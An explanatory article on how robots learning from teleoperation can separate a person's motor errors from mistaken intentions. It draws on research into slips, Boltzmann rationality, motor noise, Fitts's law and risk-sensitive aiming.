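# Separating motor error from mistaken intent in robot learning from teleoperation

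## What can come between a person's goal and the command a robot receives?

Teleoperation means controlling a robot directly, from a distance or through an interface such as a joystick, a virtual-reality headset or a breath tube. The operator moves a hand or blows into the tube, and the robot's arm, gripper or wheels move in response. Teleoperation lets people work in hazardous or inaccessible places, and it also produces the recordings from which robots learn, as *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) points out. Making these recordings has become a job. In *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), the Los Angeles Times described a worker who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoid robots.

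People with severe motor impairments can use a teleoperated robot arm to fetch what their own arms cannot, but the interface limits how they can control it. Gopinath (2022), in *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, describes how the people with the greatest impairment have the most limited interfaces available to them. A joystick has two or three axes, while a sip-and-puff tube, which the user operates by breath, has one. The arm that Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall connected to such a tube in *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* needs seven: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. Its users therefore move the arm along one dimension at a time and switch between "modes" to reach the others. Each switch could introduce an error, and one man with a spinal cord injury switched mode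 135 times in a 455-second attempt to fetch a cup from a shelf without assistance.

In shared autonomy, the person's commands and the robot's own assistance together determine the motion. The robot might blend its signal with the person's, take turns with them, or let them choose the destination and control the movement there itself. Full automation would be simpler in some ways, but Gopinath reports a growing consensus that users of assistive devices do not want to hand over all control. A participant sheet in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) instructs operators to concentrate on coarse movements while a software "copilot" corrects local errors of position and orientation. This division of labour assumes that the coarse movement reflects the operator's intention and that small deviations are mistakes.

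Behavioural cloning learns from demonstrations without a theory of how a person's goals lead to their actions. It trains a policy (the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does) to reproduce the recorded actions, and treats each command as the right answer for its situation, so the policy learns the person's fumbles too. Inverse reinforcement learning needs such a theory, because it looks for the goal or reward (a score for outcomes) that best explains what the person did. The robot can then pursue that reward by its own means in situations nobody demonstrated. An error can distort the inferred reward, because the algorithm may treat the fumble as something the person wanted.

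### From the goal to the motor

Suppose a person wants to hold a cup that stands on a table with a glass to its left. The robot's gripper hovers in front of them, midway between the cup and the glass. The person has been steering towards the cup, but now the joystick registers "left", towards the glass.

Several things come between the wish for the cup and that "left": a belief about the robot, a chosen action, an intended movement, the movement the hand makes, the signal the interface produces from it, and finally the command that reaches the motors, which is all the robot receives. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes most of this sequence as a gulf that the user of any machine has to cross in four steps: forming an intention, specifying the actions, executing them and making contact with the input device. Nothing physical happens until the third step.

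An operator can make exactly the movement they intended and still send the wrong command, because they are mistaken about how the machine responds. Norman's example is a novice sailor, who may be wrong about which way the tiller turns the boat. Robot arms can cause the same confusion. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), a sideways push on the joystick moves the gripper along an axis fixed to the robot's base, so left and right would be reversed for an operator facing such a robot. People also misjudge how strongly a machine will respond. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three engines to land a spacecraft. The players crashed often and steered as though gravity were weaker than it was. Their inputs would have been closer to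 optimal in a slower version of the game.

A person can also understand the arm well and still choose a bad movement. For example, they might swing it left to reach behind the cup without noticing that its elbow will knock a glass off the table.

The person then has to turn the chosen action into a physical movement. On the breath tube, a hard puff or sip changes the mode and a soft one moves the robot arm, and someone under pressure can pick the wrong one. Even when they pick the right one, their body may not carry it out accurately. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues list tremor, spasticity, fatigue and stress among the causes, and give the example of a joystick push that the person means as 90 degrees but the device measures as 80. That ten-degree error may not matter much, but a soft puff that comes out hard switches the mode instead of moving the arm.

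Input devices add errors of their own. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020), which bases its assistance on a model that separates intended from measured actions, mentions faulty equipment and saliva in the straw of a sip-and-puff device. Hand tracking also introduces errors. *A Bilateral Teleoperation Framework for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that careful design did not eliminate errors from tracking, from converting a human hand's pose into a robot's, from delay and from human variability. Human and robot arms also bend in different places, so a virtual-reality controller can request a pose that the robot's joints cannot reach. According to *UniBiDex* (2026), this leads to commands the operator never intended. In a log of commands, errors caused by the equipment can look exactly like clumsiness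 on the operator's part.

People watch the robot and correct some errors as they go, but delay makes this harder. In the simulated reaching task of *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (2026), longer delays made the initial reach less accurate across directions and distances, with or without assistance.

### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists distinguish errors in carrying out a plan from errors in the plan itself. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as the performance of an action that the person did not intend. He left out errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems, which belong to what Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, calls mistakes. Reason asks whether the person intended to act at all and, if so, whether the actions went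 as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If the actions went as planned but missed the desired outcome, the plan was probably at fault, and the error is a mistake. For example, a doctor who writes 5 milligrams but meant 0.5 has made a slip, while one who applies the wrong formula for a patient with kidney disease and accurately writes down the result has made a mistake.

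The psychologists' category of slips is somewhat wider than motor error, which here means a difference between the action a person intended at the interface and the action they physically produced. Norman counts "mode errors" as slips. For example, a typist who believes the text editor is in typing mode when it is in command mode presses the intended keys and destroys the manuscript. In robot teleoperation, this kind of error counts as mistaken intent, because the person carried out the action they intended but chose the wrong one based on a false belief. Norman also describes setting out for the fish shop and driving home out of habit. This case is borderline, since the driver's movements were not clumsy, but it counts as motor error under the definition here because the driver made a different turn from the one they had planned.

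Norman also observed that people catch many slips as they make them, sometimes just too late to stop. A robot can use these quick corrections to help identify slips. A push to the left that the person reverses at once looks more like a slip than a push they hold, although a change of mind would look the same.

### Three readings of "left"

The joystick's "left" command could be a motor error, where the person meant to push right but their hand jerked. It could also be mistaken intent, where the person wanted the cup but pushed left on purpose because they thought the control worked the other way round. Or the person may want the glass, which the robot had not expected.

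Typing errors show the same ambiguity. *Reducing number entry errors* considers a number typed with one decimal point too many. The machine receives the same characters whether the user hit the key twice by accident, thought a full stop at the end of a number was harmless, or wanted to conceal false accounts.

If the person's hand jerked, the robot should act on the command they meant to give. It can ignore the "left" or replace it with "right", and continue to the cup. A robot learning from the session should drop or correct that moment of the recording, because it gives no information about what the person wants.

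Smoothing and filtering can't correct a command based on a wrong belief, because the command is steady and deliberate. The robot has to work out what the person expected "left" to do and then do that, or show them how the control works. Reddy and colleagues took the first approach, translating players' commands in the game Lunar Lander. On a seven-point scale, players' agreement that the game had carried out their *intended* actions rose from 2.75 without assistance to 5.25 with it. Their agreement that it had carried out their actions rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant. Translation would not help a person who has mistaken the glass for the cup. That person needs information, and a robot that goes to the cup without telling them is overriding something they meant to do.

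If the person wants the glass, both kinds of help do harm. The robot should follow the command and revise its estimate of the goal. Many systems are poorly suited to this because, as *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) notes, classical shared autonomy methods choose among a predefined set of goals. If the glass is not in that set, the robot can only interpret "left" as a poor attempt to reach for something else. The same paper describes a system called SARI that hands control back when the user attempts an unfamiliar task, which at least keeps the robot from working against its user.

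The possible explanations for a "left" command predict different inputs over the next few seconds. After a jerk, the input should return to the right. A person who has the joystick directions reversed in their mind will keep pushing left until they see the arm moving the wrong way, and a person who wants the glass will push left until the gripper reaches it. But a single "left" command is consistent with all of these explanations, and there is a proof that even unlimited observation of behaviour cannot separate goals from errors without added assumptions.

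### One number for every kind of error

The assumption most robots make is the noisily rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. People choose better actions with exponentially higher probability:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value measures how well the action serves the person's goal. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and dividing each result by the sum over all available actions gives probabilities. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows without limit, the person always takes the best action.

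To infer the goal, the robot uses the formula to calculate how probable "left" would be if the person wanted the cup and if they wanted the glass, then weights each result by how probable it considered that goal beforehand. The conclusion depends heavily on β, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a push towards the person's goal has value 1, a push away from it has value 0, and the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that the person wants the cup. With β at 1, a person who wants the cup still pushes left about 27 per cent of the time, so one "left" raises the probability of the glass only from 10 to 23 per cent, and the robot treats the input as noise. With β at 5, that person pushes left less than 1 per cent of the time, so the same input raises the probability of the glass to 94 per cent, and the robot moves towards the glass.

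So β should match the person, but setting it too high is riskier than setting it too low. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Setting β too low still has a drawback, since at β = 0 the robot in the example would learn nothing from any push of the joystick.

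The deeper problem is that β is a single number, which tremor, confusion and a wrong belief about the controls all lower, even though they produce quite different errors. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who could walk to work by a short route B but takes the longer route A four days in a row. The standard model, with the goal known and the reward fixed, still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day, because it treats each departure from the best action as an independent error. People are more consistent than that. Someone who has the joystick backwards will repeatedly push the wrong way, and a robot that fits β to those pushes will model a highly predictable person as acting nearly at random.

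A goal the robot cannot represent also lowers the estimate of β. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) consider a person who pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, when the robot has no concept of distance to the table. No goal it can represent explains the push, so the estimate of β drops. Bobu and colleagues therefore treat a low β as a sign that the robot does not understand what the person wants. They concede that the method can miss an unknown goal if some goal on the robot's list explains the input tolerably well, because the mismatch then looks like slight noise. A low β alone also cannot distinguish a robot that lacks a concept from a person who has a tremor.

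*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring people's values from their actions will require richer models of their limits. Several such models exist. *Human irrationality* (2021) models short-sightedness by changing how much a simulated person discounts the future, and optimism by changing the outcomes they expect from their actions. Reddy and colleagues keep the exponential formula but calculate each action's value under the physics the player seems to believe in, so actions based on a wrong belief no longer have to be treated as noise.

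## What does human motor noise look like?

To tell a clumsy command from a deliberate one, a robot needs a description of ordinary motor noise, the variation that remains when a person tries to repeat the same movement. Even experts have it. Chaisanguanthum, Shen and Sabes (2014), in *Motor Variability Arises from a Slow Random Walk in Neural State*, studied 160 cases in which a professional baseball pitcher threw at least 70 fastballs of one kind in a single game. The standard deviation averaged 4.4 centimetres for the point where the ball left the hand and 0.59 metres per second for the speed of the throw. They note that some of this variation may be intentional, since pitchers also vary their throws for tactical reasons.

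### Stronger commands are noisier

The brain moves the arm through motor neurons, whose firing makes the muscles contract. A motor neuron's firing rate fluctuates with a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 25 per cent of its average, so the fluctuations, called signal-dependent noise, grow as the command gets stronger. This is why a person can usually repeat a gentle push on a joystick more exactly than a hard one.

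*High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling…* (Al Borno, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) credits Harris and Wolpert (1998) with the theory that this noise explains why accurate movements are slow. The theory also explains the shape of movements. It predicts that, of the many ways a hand could reach a cup in a given time, people choose the one that makes the hand's final position vary least.

The reasoning starts from how errors add up. Suppose each command carries a random error that averages zero and has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) proportional to the square of the command. Then, for a simple arm:

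variance of final position = k × Σ (cₜ × uₜ)²

Here uₜ is the command at moment t, cₜ is how far a command of size one at that moment shifts the final position, and k sets the overall noise level. Because the formula squares each command, one large command adds more variance than several small ones with the same total effect. For example, if cₜ is the same at two moments, a single command of 10 gives a sum of squares of 100, while two commands of 5 give 50.

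The most accurate plan therefore avoids sudden bursts of force. The hand speeds up and slows down gradually, and a graph of its speed over time is bell-shaped, as in real reaches. If the noise had the same size whatever the command, the best plan would be to accelerate and then brake at full force, because a quick movement leaves errors less time to accumulate. In simulations of a 10-degree eye movement lasting 50 milliseconds, both plans bring the eye to the target on time, but the eye's final position varies more under the full-force plan, and the speed curve is lopsided, unlike that of real eye movements of this size.

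In the older minimum-jerk theory, people aim for smoothness itself, choosing the movement with the least jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This predicts similar curves but doesn't explain why the brain would minimize jerk or how it could add jerk up over a movement. With signal-dependent noise, people move smoothly because it makes them more accurate, and they can learn to do this by noticing where their hand lands.

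Jerky commands can be a sign of poor control, and some robot researchers filter recordings by smoothness. But slow movements often have several speed peaks instead of one, as Al Borno and colleagues point out, so a careful operator can look jerkier than a hasty one.

### Speed against accuracy

Fitts's law describes how long a person needs to reach a target:

movement time = a + b × log₂(2A/W)

A is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants fitted to the person and the device. The logarithm is the "index of difficulty", measured in bits. For a 30-centimetre reach to a target 5 centimetres wide, 2A/W is 12 and the difficulty is about 3.6 bits. If the target is 2.5 centimetres wide, 2A/W is 24 and the difficulty is about 4.6 bits. Halving the width or doubling the distance always adds one bit.

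Each additional bit adds b to the movement time. Al Borno and colleagues use comparison data from people reaching for targets on a screen with a mouse, in which b ranges from about 0.04 to 0.20 seconds per bit. Those people would take about 40 to 200 milliseconds longer to reach the narrower target. The constants differ between devices, and in an early comparison the mouse did better than the joystick.

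Signal-dependent noise offers a simple explanation for Fitts's law. Faster movements need larger commands, which are noisier, so people aiming at a small target slow down until the spread of their movements fits inside it. A robot's fixed allowance for error will therefore often be too large for slow, careful inputs and too small for fast ones.

People don't always work to the accuracy a task demands, and some accept more misses so they can move faster. Researchers therefore often replace the target's actual width with an "effective" width calculated from the spread of the person's endpoints. If the endpoints follow a bell curve, this width covers about 96 per cent of them. A robot could use the same measurement to estimate how precise its user is.

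### Does the error arise in the plan or in the movement?

Signal-dependent noise enters while the muscles carry out a command. Van Beers and colleagues (2004) attributed most of the variation in where reaches end to this execution stage. Churchland and colleagues, in *A central source of movement variability* (2006), argued that a large part arises earlier, while the brain prepares the movement. They recorded single neurons in the cortex during a highly practised reaching task and compared the activity before each reach with the reach that followed.

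Al Borno and colleagues simulated an arm with 47 muscles and added no motor noise. A search algorithm looked for muscle commands that would carry the hand 15 centimetres to targets between 16 and 1.4 centimetres wide. The model's movements still followed Fitts's law, which accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in its average movement times. They argue that a small target rules out many of the fast reaches that would have hit a larger one, so the search more often finds a slow one. They suggest that people plan movements in a similar way.

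The fit to Fitts's law is weak evidence for this theory, since the same researchers obtained the law from much cruder models, including one with no muscles. Better evidence is that only the realistic arm also matched how much human movement times vary at each level of difficulty. Even so, the algorithm's problems in finding a good reach may not resemble the brain's.

They also recorded from the motor areas of a monkey reaching for targets of two sizes. Reaches to the 2-centimetre targets took 461 milliseconds on average, while those to the 0.75-centimetre targets took 661 milliseconds and varied more in duration. Neural activity before the reach varied less for the small targets, yet it accounted for more of the variation in duration. Execution noise alone would not produce these differences in preparation. But the small and large targets came in separate blocks, so the monkey may have prepared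 more carefully when it expected a small one. The researchers accept that signal-dependent noise could still contribute.

The experiment by Chaisanguanthum and colleagues suggests how both sides could be partly right. Two monkeys made hundreds of 7-centimetre reaches to the same targets without seeing their hands. The standard deviation was 14.3 degrees for the direction of the reaches and 12 per cent of the average for their speed. Activity in the motor areas before the reach predicted 24 per cent of the variation in speed in one monkey and 12 per cent in the other.

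Much of the variation was slow drift. A monkey's reaches gradually sped up over dozens of trials, then slowed again. Drift made up 41 per cent of the variation in speed in one monkey and 24 per cent in the other. Once the researchers removed it, brain activity predicted only about 2 per cent of the remaining variation in speed, roughly as much as recordings from an unrelated session did. They conclude that the quick changes from one reach to the next probably arise after the signal leaves these motor areas, while the drift arises in the brain, perhaps because it keeps adjusting to its latest errors. The baseball pitchers also drifted, but less.

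Drift makes errors harder to recognise because an operator can stray the same way many times without meaning to. If each error were independent of the last, a robot could treat several similar deviations in a row as a sign that the operator meant them.

Errors in planning also blur the line between error and intent. Suppose an operator decides to push the joystick right, but the hand also pushes slightly upwards. If the noise arose in the muscles, the hand departed from the plan, whereas if it arose during preparation, the upward push was already part of the plan. Such plans are quite specific. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited*, a review of theories of movement, describes how activity in the motor areas before a movement correlates with its direction, size and speed.

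It makes more sense to count the upward push as motor error even when it was part of the plan, because the person decided to push right and never chose to push upwards. Read literally, the definition of motor error as a departure from the intended action would exclude that case. Mistaken intent then covers only what the person chose to do. Whether the error arises in the plan or in carrying it out could matter for robots that people control with brain signals, because a device that read the motor areas perfectly would still reproduce errors in the plan.

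### The deviations people leave alone

People correct only some of the errors in their movements as they make them. Todorov and Jordan explain why with a theory called optimal feedback control (*Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, 2002). They assume that the brain keeps choosing the best command for the hand's current position, rather than following a fixed path to the target, and that it ignores deviations that don't affect the goal.

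There are two reasons to leave a harmless deviation alone: a correction takes effort, and the extra command adds signal-dependent noise. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, put this mathematically. Let v(x) be the lowest cost, in effort and missed goals, that the person can still expect when the hand is at x. In one dimension, the best command is:

u = −(g / z) × v′(x)

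Here g is how strongly a command moves the hand, and z combines the cost of effort with the cost of the noise that a command adds. The slope v′(x) is how quickly the expected cost rises as the hand moves away from x. The best correction is strong where the slope is steep and zero where the slope is zero, because straying a little further there does not raise the expected cost.

In one of Todorov and Jordan's simulations, two points start 20 centimetres apart and have to stop at the same place, which can be anywhere. Over many attempts, the points always stop close together, but where they meet varies a lot. When the task is instead to bring their midpoint to zero, the midpoint stays steady and the distance between the points varies. In another simulation, a moving point has to pass through two small targets on its way to a third. Its path varies least at the targets, and making one of them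 smaller reduces the variation there. Todorov and Jordan report that people in a matching experiment behaved much as the theory predicts.

The pattern of variation is therefore evidence about the goal. If someone's hand paths in 20 recordings of fetching a cup vary widely in mid-air but converge at the handle, that person probably cares about the grip but not the height of the path. A robot that held the operator to the average path would correct deviations that the person had good reason to leave alone.

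The same effect can hide signal-dependent noise. In *Neuromotor Noise, Error Tolerance and Velocity-Dependent Costs in Skilled Performance*, Sternad, Abe and colleagues (2011) had people swing a lever to throw a virtual ball around a post at a target. In one version, where the speed of a throw made little difference to its accuracy, nine people each made 900 throws, and their throws did not become more variable at higher speeds. The researchers think the shape of the task probably channelled the variation into combinations of angle and speed that did little harm to accuracy. So a robot should consider what the person is trying to do before assuming that fast inputs are less reliable than slow ones.

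Inferring goals from variation takes many attempts at the same task, so it is little help in interpreting a single odd push. It also assumes that the person can see an error and fix it. In the formula, a large z makes corrections weaker, so someone for whom each movement is tiring or very noisy may leave an error that a stronger person would fix, and a robot could mistake this for indifference to the error.

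### Tremor, weakness and delay

Disability adds errors that differ from ordinary motor noise. Tremor, for example, is rhythmic. The resting tremor of Parkinson's disease usually repeats about four to six times a second, and deliberate steering of a robot arm is mostly slower than that. A filter that removes fast oscillations can therefore remove much of a tremor, though it adds a slight lag. It can't remove as much of ordinary motor noise, because that noise also contains slow changes that look like steering.

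Spasticity causes errors that depend on the direction and speed of movement. A spastic muscle resists being stretched, and resists more strongly the faster it is stretched. A person might pull a joystick towards the body normally but fall short when pushing it away, especially in a hurry. The error recurs whenever the person repeats the movement, so a robot could learn to predict it.

Weakness limits how hard and how long a person can push, so their commands tend to fall short, mostly when the task calls for a strong or sustained push. Fatigue can look similar, but it builds up with use and eases with rest, so a measurement of a person's accuracy at the start of a session may be wrong an hour later. Bertucco, Bhanpuri and Sanger (2015), in *Perceived Cost and Intrinsic Motor Variability Modulate the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off*, note that signal-dependent noise may also increase when muscles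 tire.

Their own study compared 16 children with dystonia and 15 without, and excluded children with signs of spasticity or weakness in the arms. In dystonia, involuntary muscle contractions cause twisting or repetitive movements and make a person's movements more variable. Its severity often differed between a child's two arms. One 16-year-old scored 0 for the left arm and 3 for the right on a clinical scale. If a robot stored one noise level per person, its estimate would be wrong whenever she changed hands.

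Delay in the interface causes errors even when the operator's body works perfectly. The operator sees where the robot was a moment ago, keeps pushing after the arm has arrived, then has to bring it back. If they overshoot again on the way back, the arm swings back and forth. In a recording this might look like a slow tremor, but its rhythm changes with the length of the delay, and it stops if the operator makes a small movement and waits for the result. Delay also weakens one of the best clues to a slip, the quick reversal, because an operator who relies on watching the arm can't reverse a push until its effect appears.

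### Noise averages out and bias does not

Some motor errors scatter evenly around the movement the person intended and cancel out over many repetitions. Statisticians call these zero-mean noise. Other errors fall consistently to one side, which statisticians call bias.

Suppose a person's joystick pushes, all meant as 90 degrees, scatter around 80 with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. A single push is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased person could easily produce it. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pushes, so for 25 independent pushes it is 15/√25, or 3 degrees. Their average will usually fall between 74 and 86 degrees, which is enough to show that chance alone doesn't explain the difference from 90. More pushes will bring the average closer to 80, so collecting more demonstrations from the same person helps a robot average out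 the noise but doesn't remove the bias.

Measuring a bias doesn't identify its cause, because a badly mounted joystick, a spastic muscle, a wrong belief about the controls and a real preference for going around an obstacle can all shift the average by ten degrees. In a short session, slow drift can also look like a permanent bias. Twenty-five pushes in a row may all be off in the same direction because of slow drift, so they provide less information than 25 pushes spread over several days.

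The interface can also turn evenly distributed noise into a one-sided error. If a person's soft puffs on a sip-and-puff tube vary evenly around the right pressure, slightly soft ones may still move the arm, but ones that are too hard switch the mode. The pressure errors cancel out over time, but the unwanted switches don't. If the robot records only the resulting commands, the person will seem to keep changing mode for no reason. Recording the pressure can reveal that most of those puffs only just crossed the threshold.

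## Do people plan around their own imprecision?

A user whose soft puffs sometimes switch the mode by accident could puff a little more softly than the arm requires. A few puffs would then fail to register, but accidental mode switches would be much rarer. If people compensate like this, even their well-executed commands will differ slightly from what they want.

### The best place to aim

*Motor control is decision-making* (Wolpert and Landy, 2012) reviews pointing experiments that Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy ran from 2003 onwards to study how people allow for their own imprecision. People reached quickly towards a green circle that partly overlapped a red one. They knew how many points they would win for touching the green circle and lose for touching the red one. Because the reaches were fast, the touches scattered, and someone aiming at the middle of the green circle would sometimes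 hit the red one.

The best aim is the one with the highest average score. For movements along a line, *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* (2021) gives the formula:

G(μ) = ∫ f(x) N(x | μ, σ²) dx

μ is the point the person aims at, x is where they land and f(x) is the score for landing there. N is a bell curve centred on μ with standard deviation σ. The expected gain, G, is the integral of the scores weighted by how likely the person is to land at each point.

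Suppose a target runs from 0 to 20 millimetres. A touch inside it scores 100 points, a touch to the left of 0 loses 500, and a touch to the right of 20 scores nothing. If a person's touches have a standard deviation σ of 5 millimetres and they aim at the centre, they miss on each side about 2.3 per cent of the time and average about 84 points. If they aim at 12 millimetres instead, misses on the penalty side fall to 0.8 per cent and misses on the other side rise to 5.5 per cent, which raises their average to about 90.

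For a target like this one, the best aim is where the slope of G is zero:

best aim = centre + (σ² / width) × ln(1 + penalty / reward)

With a σ of 5 millimetres, this comes to 12.2 millimetres. Doubling the penalty to 1,000 points would move the best aim only to 13.0. Doubling σ has a much larger effect, because the formula squares it:

| Standard deviation | Best aim | Average score, aiming at the centre | Average score, best aim |
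|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 10.4 mm | 100 | 100 |
| 5 mm | 12.2 mm | 84 | 90 |
| 10 mm | 19.0 mm | −11 | 37 |

A steady person can almost ignore the penalty, but the least steady person in the table should aim almost at the far edge of the target, even though this means overshooting it 46 per cent of the time.

### How close people come

In the pointing experiments, people's aims matched the best ones to within measurement error. People also seem to allow for being less accurate when they move faster. In *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements* (Dean, Wu and Maloney, 2007), people reached for targets whose value fell steadily to zero with time, so they had to balance speed against accuracy. The performance of 13 of the 16 was indistinguishable from the optimum. Wolpert and Landy report that, outside such games, people reaching around an obstacle leave more room when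 their movements are less certain or they can't see the obstacle well.

However, people can score nearly perfectly in these experiments while badly underestimating their own scatter. Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, point out that the experiments are not very sensitive tests of what people know about their scatter. In the example above, someone whose σ is 5 millimetres but who believes it is 3 would aim at 10.8 millimetres and average about 87 points, which is 98 per cent of the best possible score.

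*Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* (2010) tested whether people adjust their aim when the shape of their motor noise changes. A large pattern replaced the circles as soon as the reach began, and on some trials it drifted left or right. The hand reflexively followed the drift, so touches scattered more from side to side than up and down. People should then have aimed further from a penalty beside the target than from one above or below it, but they shifted their aim by similar amounts in both cases. Wolpert and Landy conclude that people behaved as if their noise were the same in every direction. This matters for robot control because some users' errors, such as those caused by spasticity, depend on direction.

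### Where a person aims is not always where they want to end up

Suppose a robot watches the least steady person in the table touch the target many times. Their touches average 19 millimetres, so a robot that took this average as the goal would learn to touch the target's edge. The person would prefer to touch safely inside the target, and aimed at the edge only to allow for their own scatter. A robot with a steadier arm needs a smaller allowance, and would miss more often than necessary if it copied the person's.

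Similarly, someone reaching for the cup with a glass to its left may steer to the right of the cup's handle for fear of knocking the glass over. If there is a bowl further to the right, a robot that infers the goal from the direction of travel will assign a higher probability to the person wanting the bowl.

The robot can't tell from the offset alone how strongly the person wants to avoid the glass. In the worked example, an aim of 12.2 millimetres is best both for someone with a σ of 5 millimetres and a penalty of 500 points and for someone with a σ of 7 millimetres and a penalty of about 150. The robot therefore needs a separate measurement of the person's motor noise.

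People may also aim between possible goals because they haven't yet decided, or don't yet know, which one to reach for. Wong, Green and Isaacs (2022), in *Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success*, showed people two possible targets and revealed the correct one only after the hand had started to move. Some people committed to one target at once, while others headed between the two and turned when they learned which was correct. People with a greater appetite for risk and reward tended to head between the targets more often. Wong and colleagues favour the view that such a reach is a strategy of its own, because differences in reward and in the chance of success shifted the two kinds of reach in different directions. Another theory is that it is an average of two plans the brain has prepared. Under either theory, someone steering a robot arm towards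 the gap between a cup and a glass may be keeping both options open.

### Nine days of practice

Most of the evidence that people plan well comes from tasks where the best aiming point lies inside the target and a small error in aiming reduces the reward only a little. People do worse when the reward keeps rising up to a limit and drops sharply beyond it. Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2016), in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, asked 15 people to press a button as close as possible to 2.3 seconds after a signal. They won more points the closer they came, up to 100, but got nothing if they were slightly late. The best strategy was to aim a little early, by an amount that depended on how much their timing varied.

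Over nine days and 2,250 trials, people's timing became more consistent and their scores rose. Their choice of when to press improved much less. The average gap between their aim and the best one shrank from the first day to the ninth, but 10 of the 15 people were still aiming suboptimally at the end. Some consistently pressed too close to the deadline and others too far from it. People usually erred in the same direction on the last day as on the first.

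One of the risk-takers aimed close to the deadline whether their timing was erratic or steady. A cautious participant correctly aimed closer to the deadline as their timing improved, but always left too large a margin. When Ota and colleagues rewarded late presses in the same way as early ones, people showed no significant bias. So the errors came from choosing an aim under risk rather than from a general tendency to press early or late.

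*Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* (Ota, Shinya and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people misjudge where to aim because they don't know how variable their movements are, and found that showing them did not help. It used a reaching version of the task, in which people won more points the closer they came to a line and nothing if they crossed it. On the second day, about half of the 21 participants saw a plot of their last 50 endpoints after each block of trials. Their aims were off by an average of 0.39 centimetres, compared with 0.30 for those who saw no plot, and the difference was not significant.

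The participants then did a task that didn't depend on their own movements. They saw a picture of a spread of endpoints and slid it to where they thought it would earn the most, but they still chose suboptimal positions. This suggests that people have the information but can't combine it correctly with the rewards. If so, a robot that only shows its users how shaky they are is unlikely to fix their aim.

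### Which feedback helps?

*The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* (Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe, 2026) compared several kinds of feedback in an experiment with 120 people. Participants made quick eye movements to a bar. Landing on one half won points and landing on the other lost them, and both rewards and penalties grew towards the middle. The largest penalty was twice the largest reward, so the best place to land was on the rewarded side, a modest distance from the middle.

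People did best when they saw their score after every movement. Seeing where they had landed was less useful, and so were summaries of their last 30 movements. The summaries described their scatter more directly, but they consisted of statistics such as averages and ranges, which may have been hard to use. Even the best group tended to take too much risk. Before the researchers added any noise, 47 per cent of its movements landed between the middle of the bar and the best region, and 23 per cent landed on the cautious side.

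In the second half of the experiment, Wolf and colleagues added random errors to the feedback, so that people seemed less accurate than they were. To keep scoring well, people needed to move their aim roughly 0.24 to 0.28 degrees away from the penalty. On average they moved it 0.09 degrees, about a third of that. The researchers had told participants that a different algorithm was now working out where they had looked, so they may have blamed the equipment for the extra errors and not adjusted fully.

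If hand tracking or a worn joystick makes a person's commands to a robot arm noisier, they may see this as the machine's problem and keep aiming as they did before. It would therefore be risky to interpret their commands as if they had allowed for interface noise.

### Different attitudes to risk

In *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task* (2009), Wu, Delgado and Maloney had the same people choose between lotteries in two forms, one with the odds given as numbers and the other with odds that depended on their own movements. Their example is a choice between a 24 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $36. Both are worth $7.20 on average, so anyone who consistently prefers one of them is responding to something other than the average.

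People took more risks when the lottery depended on their movements. The researchers explained this with a standard formula for how people distort probabilities:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

Here p is the real probability and w(p) is the weight a person gives it. If γ is 1, the two are equal. If γ is below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, which is what they usually do with money. In the movement task they did the opposite, which corresponds to a γ above 1. With a γ of 1.3, for instance, a 5 per cent chance would count as 1.6 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 95 per cent. The value people placed on the prizes did not differ consistently between the two tasks.

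If the same distortion applies to accidents, an operator may treat a small chance of hitting the glass as almost zero and steer too close. This is an extrapolation, because the lotteries only involved winning.

People also differ in how they feel about variability itself. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, let people choose between a movement with a fixed effort and a gamble. In the gamble they tried to hit a small target. If they hit it, they had to push against a spring over a shorter distance than in the fixed option, and if they missed, over a longer one. The researchers described each person's choices with a simple formula:

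value = −(average distance) + θ × (variance of distance)

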